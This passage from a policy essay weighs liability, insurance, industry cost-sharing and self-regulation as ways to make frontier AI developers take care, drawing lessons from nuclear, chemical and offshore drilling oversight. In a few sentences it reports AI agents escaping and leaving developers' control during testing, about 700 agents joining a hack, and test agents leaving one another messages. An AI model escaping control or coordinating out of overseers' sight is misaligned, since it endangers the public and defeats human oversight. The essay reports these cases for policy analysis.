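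The arguments for liability are fairly weak for frontier AI. Developers know their own models best, but they don't clearly know more than governments about how likely a catastrophe is. Overseeing a dozen companies is also cheap compared with the possible losses. Three hundred experts at $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, which would be worth it if they lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.015 percentage points.

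The arguments against relying on liability are stronger. A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Victims might never learn which model a terrorist had used, and many might not be alive to sue.

### How much of the loss a developer faces

Let x be what a developer spends on care, p(x) the chance of a catastrophe at that level of spending, and H the harm. Society wants to minimize the cost of care plus the expected harm:

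x + p(x)H

The developer can't lose more than its assets, A. It may also escape suit or pay only years later, so it multiplies what it would owe by a discount, d, between 0 and 1. It therefore minimizes

x + p(x) · d · min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is whichever of the two is smaller. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if A is less than H, because no court can make it pay in full.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and the developer has $100 billion. Victims have a 50% chance of winning in court and would collect after ten years. If the developer discounts future money by 5% a year, each dollar it could lose counts as about 30 cents today, so d is about 0.3. Its expected loss is then about $30 billion in present value, or 3% of the harm.

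Suppose also that the developer starts with a 1% yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, and that each $100 million it spends on care in a year halves that chance. The first $100 million cuts its expected payment from $300 million to $150 million, so it is worth spending. The next $100 million would save only $75 million, so the developer stops there. The public would want it to spend $600 million.

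| What the developer would lose | Share of the harm | Spending on care | Remaining yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $1 trillion, for certain | 100% | $600 million | 1 in 6,400 |
| $1 trillion, with d at 0.3 | 30% | $400 million | 1 in 1,600 |
| $100 billion, for certain | 10% | $300 million | 1 in 800 |
| $100 billion, with d at 0.3 | 3% | $100 million | 1 in 200 |

A successful developer's shares may be worth much more than $100 billion, but much of that value comes from expected future profits, which a catastrophe could destroy before any victim collected damages. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, further harm doesn't increase the company's loss, so a developer that thought only about liability would work no harder to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe than a $100 billion one.

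The formula assumes that the developer is liable whenever its model causes harm. Courts often require proof of negligence instead, which in theory could help, because a developer that spent enough on care would owe nothing. But if a court required $600 million of care, a developer would still rather be negligent, since spending $100 million on care and facing an expected payment of $150 million would cost it only $250 million in total.

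Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone falls short in his analysis because regulators know too little about the risk, and liability alone does because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes much the same view in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei argues that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety.

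### What else a developer would lose

A catastrophe would expose a developer to lawsuits and also endanger the people who run it. That personal danger gives them a motive to be careful that few factory owners have.

An executive's fear of dying in a catastrophe is a weaker selfish motive than it sounds. In an earlier example, a delay cost a developer $300 million and cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. An executive who owned 2% of the company would bear $6 million of that cost. Even if the catastrophe would certainly kill him, the delay would be worth $6 million to him only if he valued his own life at $6 billion or more. Viscusi and Zeckhauser put the economic value of preventing one expected death at around $9 million. A billionaire may well value his own life much more than that. Most people would also think of their families and of everyone else, but then they would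 be acting at least partly out of conscience.

Executives may also underestimate the danger. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfidence among the biases to expect in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. A founder who underestimates the chance of a catastrophe tenfold will take too little care even if he would bear the whole loss.

A single accident might also close the company, whether or not anyone sued. The developer in the table would then be certain to lose its $100 billion, and it would bear 10% of the harm instead of 3%. That is a substantial improvement, but the remaining risk would be eight times what the public would choose.

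Anthropic told investors about dangers like these when it prepared to sell shares in October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risks, including the risk that an accident at another developer would hurt Anthropic. The filing also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that it contained little about the risks to everyone else. One would expect this of a document written for shareholders, who have much more reason to ask about their own losses than about the rest of the $1 trillion.

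### Anthropic's delay

The best evidence for voluntary restraint is that developers have sometimes made real sacrifices. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training its next model, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted at least six weeks to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work.

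Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the median estimate of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. The group expected more from the 14-day rule, which could postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

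The six-week delay could reduce the risk without changing when capabilities arrive, if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal. An estimate of the arrival date therefore isn't enough to judge whether the delay was worthwhile, and the public will have trouble finding out whether it reduced the risk.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, that a safer company was worth more, or both. Anthropic deserves credit for acting before anyone forced it to, but a delay that shareholders welcomed is weak evidence of what a developer would do if they objected.

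### Competition and the right to relax

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They warned that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Suppose two developers are each considering a safety delay. If both wait, each loses $100 million in sales, but if only one waits, it loses $300 million because customers move to its rival. If each faces only $30 million in expected liability from going ahead, neither will wait. If that figure rises to $200 million, each will wait only if it expects the other to. At that level, liability works only if each developer has some assurance about what its rival will do. A law that made both wait would provide that assurance, and each would lose $100 million instead of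 the $300 million it would lose by waiting alone.

OpenAI addressed this problem in an April 2025 update to its safety framework, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

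The clause has some logic, because if terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards will prevent fewer attacks for the same spending. The conditions also rule out simply copying the rival, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. If several developers adopted such clauses, one careless company could lead all the others to relax their safeguards, each believing that its own contribution to the risk was small.

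Competition can also push developers toward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that rivals almost always became much more interested in a practice once a few recruits had mentioned it. This rewards caution only for practices that recruits hear about and care about. Recruits must also be able to tell useful practices from ones that merely sound responsible.

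Within a day of Amodei's September call to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). But Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

### Charging for near misses

In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make developers pay for risking catastrophes they couldn't compensate. When an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate, and the developer's conduct also risked a catastrophe too large to compensate, Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the larger risk.

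Suppose one near miss in 1,000 would turn into a $1 trillion catastrophe. A court that charged $1 billion for each near miss would make the developer pay for all of the expected harm. A company with $100 billion could afford that, and it would have to pay while it could still change its behavior.

Nobody knows what share of near misses would escalate, though. If only one in 100,000 would, the correct charge is $10 million, and a court that charged $1 billion could drive a company out of useful work. Weil's proposal also requires a victim with a claim, and there may be none if a model tried to escape and failed.

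Weil would also have to persuade courts or a legislature to allow punitive damages without malicious or reckless conduct, which American courts usually require. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm would be constitutional. A near miss that did $10 million of damage would therefore ordinarily support less than $100 million in punitive damages, far below the $1 billion in the example.

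Charging heavily for near misses would also give developers more reason to conceal them. If only one in ten were discovered, courts would have to charge $10 billion for each to have the same effect, which would strengthen the incentive to hide them. The proposal therefore works best alongside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a much heavier penalty for concealment.

### Whether insurers could do the regulator's job

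Requiring developers to buy insurance is another way to make them pay for the loss early. Suppose the law made the developer in the table buy $500 billion of cover, five times its assets. With a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and d still at 0.3, a fair premium would be $1.5 billion a year. Halving the chance would cut the premium by $750 million a year, five times what the developer saved when it faced liability alone.

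This works only if the insurer can tell that the developer has become safer. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless developers the same, and buying insurance may even make developers less careful because the insurer will pay for the losses, an effect economists call "moral hazard". Trout describes ways for insurers to counter it, such as leaving some of the loss with the customer, monitoring its behavior and refusing cover to firms that don't follow good practices. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. A mandate would therefore shift the problem of seeing how safe a developer is from the public to the insurer, which can demand private information and has its own money at risk.

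An insurer would find this risk very hard to price because, unlike car insurers, who have data on millions of accidents, it has no past AI catastrophes to study. It could ask experts, test a developer's security and estimate how an attack might unfold. But if the resulting estimates of the chance of a catastrophe ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100, the fair premium for $100 billion of cover would range from $10 million to $1 billion. The insurer might then charge all developers close to the top of that range, which would do little to reward the careful ones.

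Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being largely independent. If 10,000 houses each have a 1% yearly chance of burning down, and fires don't spread between them, about 100 will burn in a typical year and almost never more than 140, so the insurer can collect enough in premiums to pay for them. But a dozen AI developers use similar methods, so one newly discovered flaw could produce claims against several of them at once. An attack exploiting that flaw might also lead to claims on the insurer's property, life and cyber policies.

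An insurer must therefore hold large reserves. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year. But if the insurer held the full $100 billion solely for this risk, and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, the reserve would cost another $5 billion a year. A developer that halved its risk would save $50 million on a premium of $5.1 billion. Insurers can reduce this cost by holding the same money against unrelated disasters, such as earthquakes, but they can cover only so much. In 2025 the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital to cover all risks combined. Anthropic warned in its share filing that catastrophic AI losses could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*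 (2026).

Trout considers it undisputed that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but how often they do is contested. Supporters can point to insurers that enforced safety codes, audited customers and paid for safety research. Critics have found insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent, because for years many insurers relied on questionnaires about a customer's security and became much stricter only after ransomware attacks cost them heavily around 2020. An insurer that learns mainly from claims would learn about AI catastrophes too late.

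Trout thinks insurance could still do a lot for frontier AI, but only under a carefully designed mandate. He favors a single specialized insurer, preferably owned by the developers it covers, that would cover catastrophes and leave routine losses to other insurers. He would also bar developers from meeting the mandate by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't pay for this research. His proposal would avoid a price war between insurers, and a single insurer could afford to employ experts who knew every major developer well. But that insurer would then be much like a supervisor, and would have the same trouble recognizing which precautions work.

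LawAI's case for using insurers instead of developer-paid verifiers is sound where losses are frequent enough that insurers who misjudge risk lose money. But an insurer that undercharges for a 1-in-1,000 risk will most likely make money for decades, and the managers who set the price may have retired before the insurer has to pay a claim.

### Sharing the bill, as nuclear operators do

American nuclear law spreads the cost of a serious accident across the industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the owner of each large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute too, at roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total some $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle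 any further losses.

A similar fund for AI could collect up to $10 billion from each of a dozen developers, or $120 billion in all. This would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others. If a developer thought a rival had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, that risk could add $100 million a year to its own expected contribution, so it would have good reason to demand access to the rival's tests. Developers that now keep quiet about one another to protect a shared reputation would have to weigh that reputation against the money they might owe.

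But $120 billion is still only 12% of the harm in the earlier example, and developers might not be able to pay even that. Nuclear utilities have fairly steady income from selling electricity, which people would still need after an accident, whereas AI developers could all lose most of their value on the same day. The nuclear fund is also an uncertain guide, because no American accident has been large enough to require payments from the other owners. The Japanese government estimated that the 2011 Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, more than ten times the size of the American fund.

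Trout finds that insurance works best when liability doesn't depend on fault or falls on a single party. Nuclear law has elements of both, so victims have less to prove and insurers know who will pay. Amodei would instead hold AI companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. A developer can then argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the disaster, a defense that is especially useful when the harm has no precedent.

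### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may give an early indication of how courts will treat that defense. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in an environment it knew was flawed, and ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

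OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It cited the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack. This may persuade a judge that OpenAI behaved no worse than its rivals. But if every major lab knew about the problem, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

The case tests whether a state can make a developer pay before a catastrophe happens. It won't directly settle what the victims of one would have to prove, because the state relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.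 If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, the total would be $1.75 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every customer who had read a misleading promise about safety, the total could be enormous. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

A victory for California would make it riskier for any developer to ignore a near miss, since its own records could later show that it had been warned. It could also make some developers reluctant to keep such records or look for problems. Courts could reduce that temptation by holding developers responsible for dangers that a reasonable search would have revealed, but they would then have to decide what counts as a reasonable search for an unprecedented danger.

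## How self-regulation fared in other industries with rare disasters

Courts have barely begun to consider what a careful AI developer should look for, but nuclear, chemical and oil companies have faced the risk of rare disasters for decades, and some tried to regulate themselves. Nobody could directly measure the chance of a meltdown or a blowout, so people had to judge these companies by indirect evidence. Self-regulation could work only if that evidence was a good guide to the danger and the people who saw it had some power over a careless company.

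### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on.

The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public and the utilities that owned reactors. Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Every American nuclear operator has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

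About every two years, INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant. They watch the staff at work, test control room crews in a simulator and look for signs that managers tolerate problems. Some of the team work for other utilities, so they know how a well-run plant operates. The team gives the utility a list of things to improve and a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). When INPO described the system in 2007, no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

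According to INPO, each chief executive hears the plant's grade in private. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes a harsher practice in which INPO's president showed every utility's grades to the assembled chief executives at a closed annual meeting. Those with the lowest grades had to sit there while their peers looked at them.

If embarrassment doesn't work, INPO's chief executive can go to the utility's board. As a last resort INPO can suspend a member, which it had never done by 2007. Suspension would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer for the utilities, also reads INPO's reports on its members. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), written by a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the pressures that make the system work.

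The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backs up self-regulation by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with the power to shut a plant down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the commission INPO's assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

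The public sees almost none of this, because members keep INPO's reports confidential and avoid involving them in lawsuits. Even people who live next to a plant can't look up its grade. The visibility condition is still met, because the other utilities, the insurer and to some extent the regulator can see how a plant performs, and all of them have some power over its owner.

Secrecy probably also makes plants more candid. In 2007 they were sending INPO more than 2,000 reports of problems a year, or 30 to 40 from each plant, usually within 50 days. When one plant found damage in a cylinder of an emergency generator, other plants could check their own generators before they failed. The plant in Pennsylvania might have learned about the valve problem in Ohio through a system like this.

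### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's trade association, collects the figures. In 1980 the median plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By 2000 the median plant produced 91% and had no such shutdowns. By 2018, workers' radiation doses and accident rates were about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

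INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvement. NEI also credits the utilities' own safety culture, the regulator, and the regulator's decision to concentrate on the most dangerous failures. The government tightened its rules after Three Mile Island just as INPO was starting work, and operators were gaining experience. Closures of poor plants may also have improved the averages, although NEI found that closures made little difference after 2000.

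The usual way to separate these causes would be to compare INPO's members with similar operators that stayed out, but there weren't any. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where almost every firm joins at the same time. It would be just as hard to measure the effect of a safety institute that every frontier AI developer joined.

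Many of these improvements also made money. An owner can't sell electricity from a reactor that has shut down, so it has a good reason to prevent unexpected shutdowns whether or not INPO is watching. A harder test is whether the system catches problems that are expensive to look for.

INPO, the American nuclear industry's self-regulator, failed to catch a dangerous defect at the Davis-Besse plant. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The federal regulator had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but had let it run until February. INPO's teams had been visiting for two decades, and the federal regulator had inspectors stationed at the plant. Both had real power over the owner, but neither found the hole. INPO blamed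 weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, made every American plant study the case and began special visits to look for this kind of leak.

American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. By the rule of three, that rules out a yearly risk above about 1 in 1,300 per reactor. With 95 reactors, a risk just below that limit would still mean a meltdown about every 14 years. The true risk is probably much lower, but the evidence for this comes from engineers' models of how reactors fail and counts of the smaller failures that could start an accident, and AI developers have no models or counts as good as these.

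### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry launched its own program, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s. Bhopal had damaged the reputation of every chemical company, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favorable opinion of the industry. The main trade association required all its members to join.

King and Lenox describe a program that resembles AI safety frameworks. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets. The pollution code required continuing reductions without specifying their size, so a firm might have met it by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a firm for falling short.

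To find out whether Responsible Care reduced pollution, King and Lenox studied data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants. Federal law requires plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level they expected for its size and type of business. Firms in the program were dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly.

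That second finding was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms. This version of the test relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Their results therefore give no sign that the program helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully claim large reductions even though firms outside the program were doing at least as well.

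Chemical firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, which makes it hard to compare members with nonmembers. If firms with unusually dirty processes join because they need the good publicity, the program will look less effective than it is. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this by looking for factors that made a firm more likely to join but didn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has already done some of the work, but nothing has changed at its plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana then differs from pollution at similar plants outside the program, the program is a plausible cause.

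Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, the study estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase would offset three to four years of progress. An earlier draft, which used fewer plants, found no reduction on average and increases of 7% to 9% in some of its analyses. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither the draft nor the later study found the promised reduction.

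The results for accidents were more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three.

This number needs careful interpretation because the plants in the program had more accidents than the others. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, gives the raw rates and what their model implies.

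| | Accidents per 100 plants each year |
|---|---|
| Plants outside the program, as recorded | 1.12 |
| Plants in the program, as recorded | 1.59 |
| Plants in the program, as modeled | 1.32 |
| The same plants without the program, as modeled | 4.31 |

The 69% fall is the difference between the last two rows. It implies that without Responsible Care, members would have had almost four times as many accidents per plant as other firms. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but that is a large gap to attribute to unmeasured differences. The estimate is based on 304 accidents and is significant only at the 10% level. When the economists matched each member plant with similar plants outside the program, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a fall of roughly 30%. For fatal accidents alone, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

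The benefit may also have faded. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found that membership had no significant effect on accidents. They suggest that the program helped mainly in its early years, or that other firms caught up.

From 2005 the association required every member to get outside certification, which critics had long demanded. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant change in accidents at 1,136 plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement could have gone undetected, but emissions are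 much easier to measure. The certifiers examined firms' management systems, and a firm can have all the required procedures without polluting less.

### Whether visibility explains the difference

Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, seem to have improved on accidents but not on pollution. Visibility alone can't explain the difference, because outsiders could see both. Firms had to report serious accidents to the government, and anyone could look up how many pounds of each chemical a plant had released, which is far more than anyone can look up about an AI developer's contribution to catastrophic risk. If self-regulation works where outsiders can see how firms perform, the program should have reduced pollution too.

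Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to how much the firm gained from each improvement. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs. Managers can often reduce the risk by paying more attention to safety, and workers have good reason to help. Reducing pollution may require new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people downwind. Many of the reported chemicals were not regulated, so a firm often saved nothing by emitting less of them.

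The visibility condition can still be reasonably defended, because the published figures were in pounds of chemicals with unfamiliar names, and few people could have turned them into an estimate of harm. Responsible Care may also have made the public less likely to look. King and Lenox warn that membership can act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless firms look alike. They found that nonmembers began to improve faster after the program started, while members didn't, and suggest that activists and regulators may have turned their attention to nonmembers.

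Both explanations are probably partly right, and both count against voluntary AI safety. The harm from an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the company, as pollution does, and would be much harder to foresee. The accident results do suggest that voluntary programs can help with dangers that mainly threaten the company itself, such as a competitor stealing an AI developer's models.

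None of these studies tests whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely. The United States had no chemical accident on that scale before or after the program began, so economists studied harms they could count.

### Offshore drilling before and after Deepwater Horizon

In the early 1990s, the American agency that regulated offshore drilling began encouraging, but not requiring, companies to adopt a safety management standard written by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association. Companies that followed the standard would identify hazards, plan for emergencies and check their own work.

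In 2009 the agency proposed making parts of the standard compulsory. BP objected, citing the industry's safety statistics as evidence that the voluntary programs were very successful. Seven months later a BP well blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig.

BP was probably right about the statistics. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, managers from BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, were aboard partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. As at BP's Texas City refinery five years before, good injury figures were a poor guide to the danger of an explosion.

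In a survey of Transocean workers weeks before the disaster, 46% thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation. The crew thus had some evidence of danger but little power, while executives and regulators watched injury rates.

The government completed its rule that October, less than six months after the explosion, and required companies to follow the standard they had been free to ignore. The timing suggests that the government had long known what it wanted to do but needed a disaster to make it possible.

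One blowout doesn't prove that a compulsory standard would have prevented it. Australia already required offshore operators to plan and justify their own safety measures when a well at its Montara field blew out in August 2009 and leaked oil for ten weeks. An official inquiry found the regulator had been far too trusting. The British and Norwegian systems probably owe more to their expert inspectors than to the legal duty itself.

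The commission that investigated Deepwater Horizon also wanted the oil industry to create a private body like INPO to enforce standards of excellence. The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety but placed it within the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies. INPO does not lobby because it thinks promoting nuclear power would damage its credibility.

### When the law requires firms to manage their risks

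Legal duties to manage risk have a somewhat better record than voluntary programs, at least for harms that people can count. Bennear's 2007 study found that toxic emissions were about 30% lower in states that required factories to write a pollution-prevention plan, though some factories did not have to follow theirs. Research on Responsible Care, a voluntary program with over 100 recommended practices, used the same public emissions data and found that members polluted no less than other firms and perhaps more.

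Bennear's comparison of states is only suggestive, because a state that passes a planning law may also be putting pressure on its factories in other ways. The effect also seemed to fade after six years. But the comparison is some evidence that a firm plans more seriously when a government can demand to see the plan.

Damage claims reportedly fell by about 40% after American chemical plants came under federal rules on managing accident risks. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from those of better equipment, changes in insurance or Responsible Care, which covered many of the same plants. A few very large accidents can also account for much of the total, so a period of low claims may just be luck. The Transportation Research Board cautions that a regulator concerned mainly with catastrophes may not be able to judge from trends in incident reports whether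 its rules suit the danger.

Governments can also combine a voluntary promise with the threat of inspection. In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel published a study of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to look for, report and fix their own violations in return for lower penalties, and Short and Toffel examined which plants kept that promise.

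Plants that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment, or if they had a poor record of obeying the law and so most needed oversight.

The finding about threats complicates the argument that governments can frighten an industry into regulating itself. A threat may get every AI developer to sign a safety agreement, but some will sign only to remove the threat. Frequent inspection seems to do more than a dramatic warning. However, the study covers air pollution, where an inspector can usually tell whether a plant has broken the rules, and it is much harder to check whether a developer has kept a promise to keep catastrophic risk low.

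### What carries over to AI

People who study self-regulation often treat the nuclear and chemical industries as its best cases. *Wall Street as Community of Fate* (Omarova 2011) quotes Gunningham and Rees saying so. They reason that an industry regulates itself best when its leaders believe its survival depends on it. Omarova wanted banks to take responsibility for preventing financial crises but concluded, soon after the 2008 crash, that they lacked the incentive. If two of the most promising industries produced one apparent success and one very mixed result, AI developers shouldn't assume they will regulate themselves well.

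The table compares the conditions in those two industries with the ones AI developers face.

| | Nuclear operators in INPO | Chemical firms in Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident that prompted action | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | No catastrophe so far |
| Technology | Very similar, slow to change | Varied, mostly mature | Fairly similar, very fast to change |
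| Competition | Weak at first | Strong | Very strong |
| Who checks the firm | Peers, an insurer and a regulator | Mostly the firm itself | Mostly the firm itself, with some outside reviewers |
| Strongest penalty | Shutdown by the regulator | Expulsion, which never happened | Fines, and in Europe an order to withdraw a model |

Some of INPO's methods would be easy to copy. Its 2007 budget was $81.6 million, which is less than $7 million each if split among a dozen AI developers, and its staff of about 360 would provide about 30 people per developer. Engineers on loan from one developer could help inspect another. Developers could also send one another confidential reports of near misses and check their own models for the same problems. Such reports are promising because developers use similar methods, so a flaw that one finds may well exist elsewhere. For example, after agents in one company's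 tests began leaving one another messages, every other developer would have had good reason to search its own logs.

Nuclear inspectors have an important advantage, though, because they visit plants that have run for decades, use nearly identical technology and fail in ways engineers mostly understand. An AI developer might replace its best model several times between two INPO visits to a nuclear plant. Peer inspectors would need to stay at the AI company or return every few months, and rewrite their standards as they went.

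Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle. Ellis thinks INPO is hard to copy partly because nuclear operators had no secrets to protect from one another. Most were also regional utilities, so a plant that closed for repairs didn't lose customers to the company whose engineers had recommended the repairs. Under a similar arrangement, an AI developer would let its closest rivals examine its unreleased models, and they would profit if it took their advice to delay a release.

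The nuclear industry is now starting to face this problem. Startups with their own reactor designs have investors and intellectual property to protect, and an INPO executive told *Nuclear News* that the institute was drafting nondisclosure agreements just to talk to some of them (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). INPO's members kept sharing safety information after many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, so competition doesn't make cooperation impossible. But they had already been sharing it for years, and AI developers would have to begin as rivals. If an independent institute employed its own inspectors and borrowed no engineers from developers, fewer secrets would leak, but the inspectors might know less about the newest models.

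INPO's power also depends on arrangements that AI developers lack. A nuclear operator can't easily run a plant without insurance, and it can't legally run one without a license. A developer expelled from an AI institute could carry on as before, unless the law required it to have insurance or a license that expulsion put at risk. King and Lenox suspect that enforceable penalties explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care, and they suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can punish firms. On this view, INPO's record supports having a strong regulator alongside an industry body, rather than an industry body alone.

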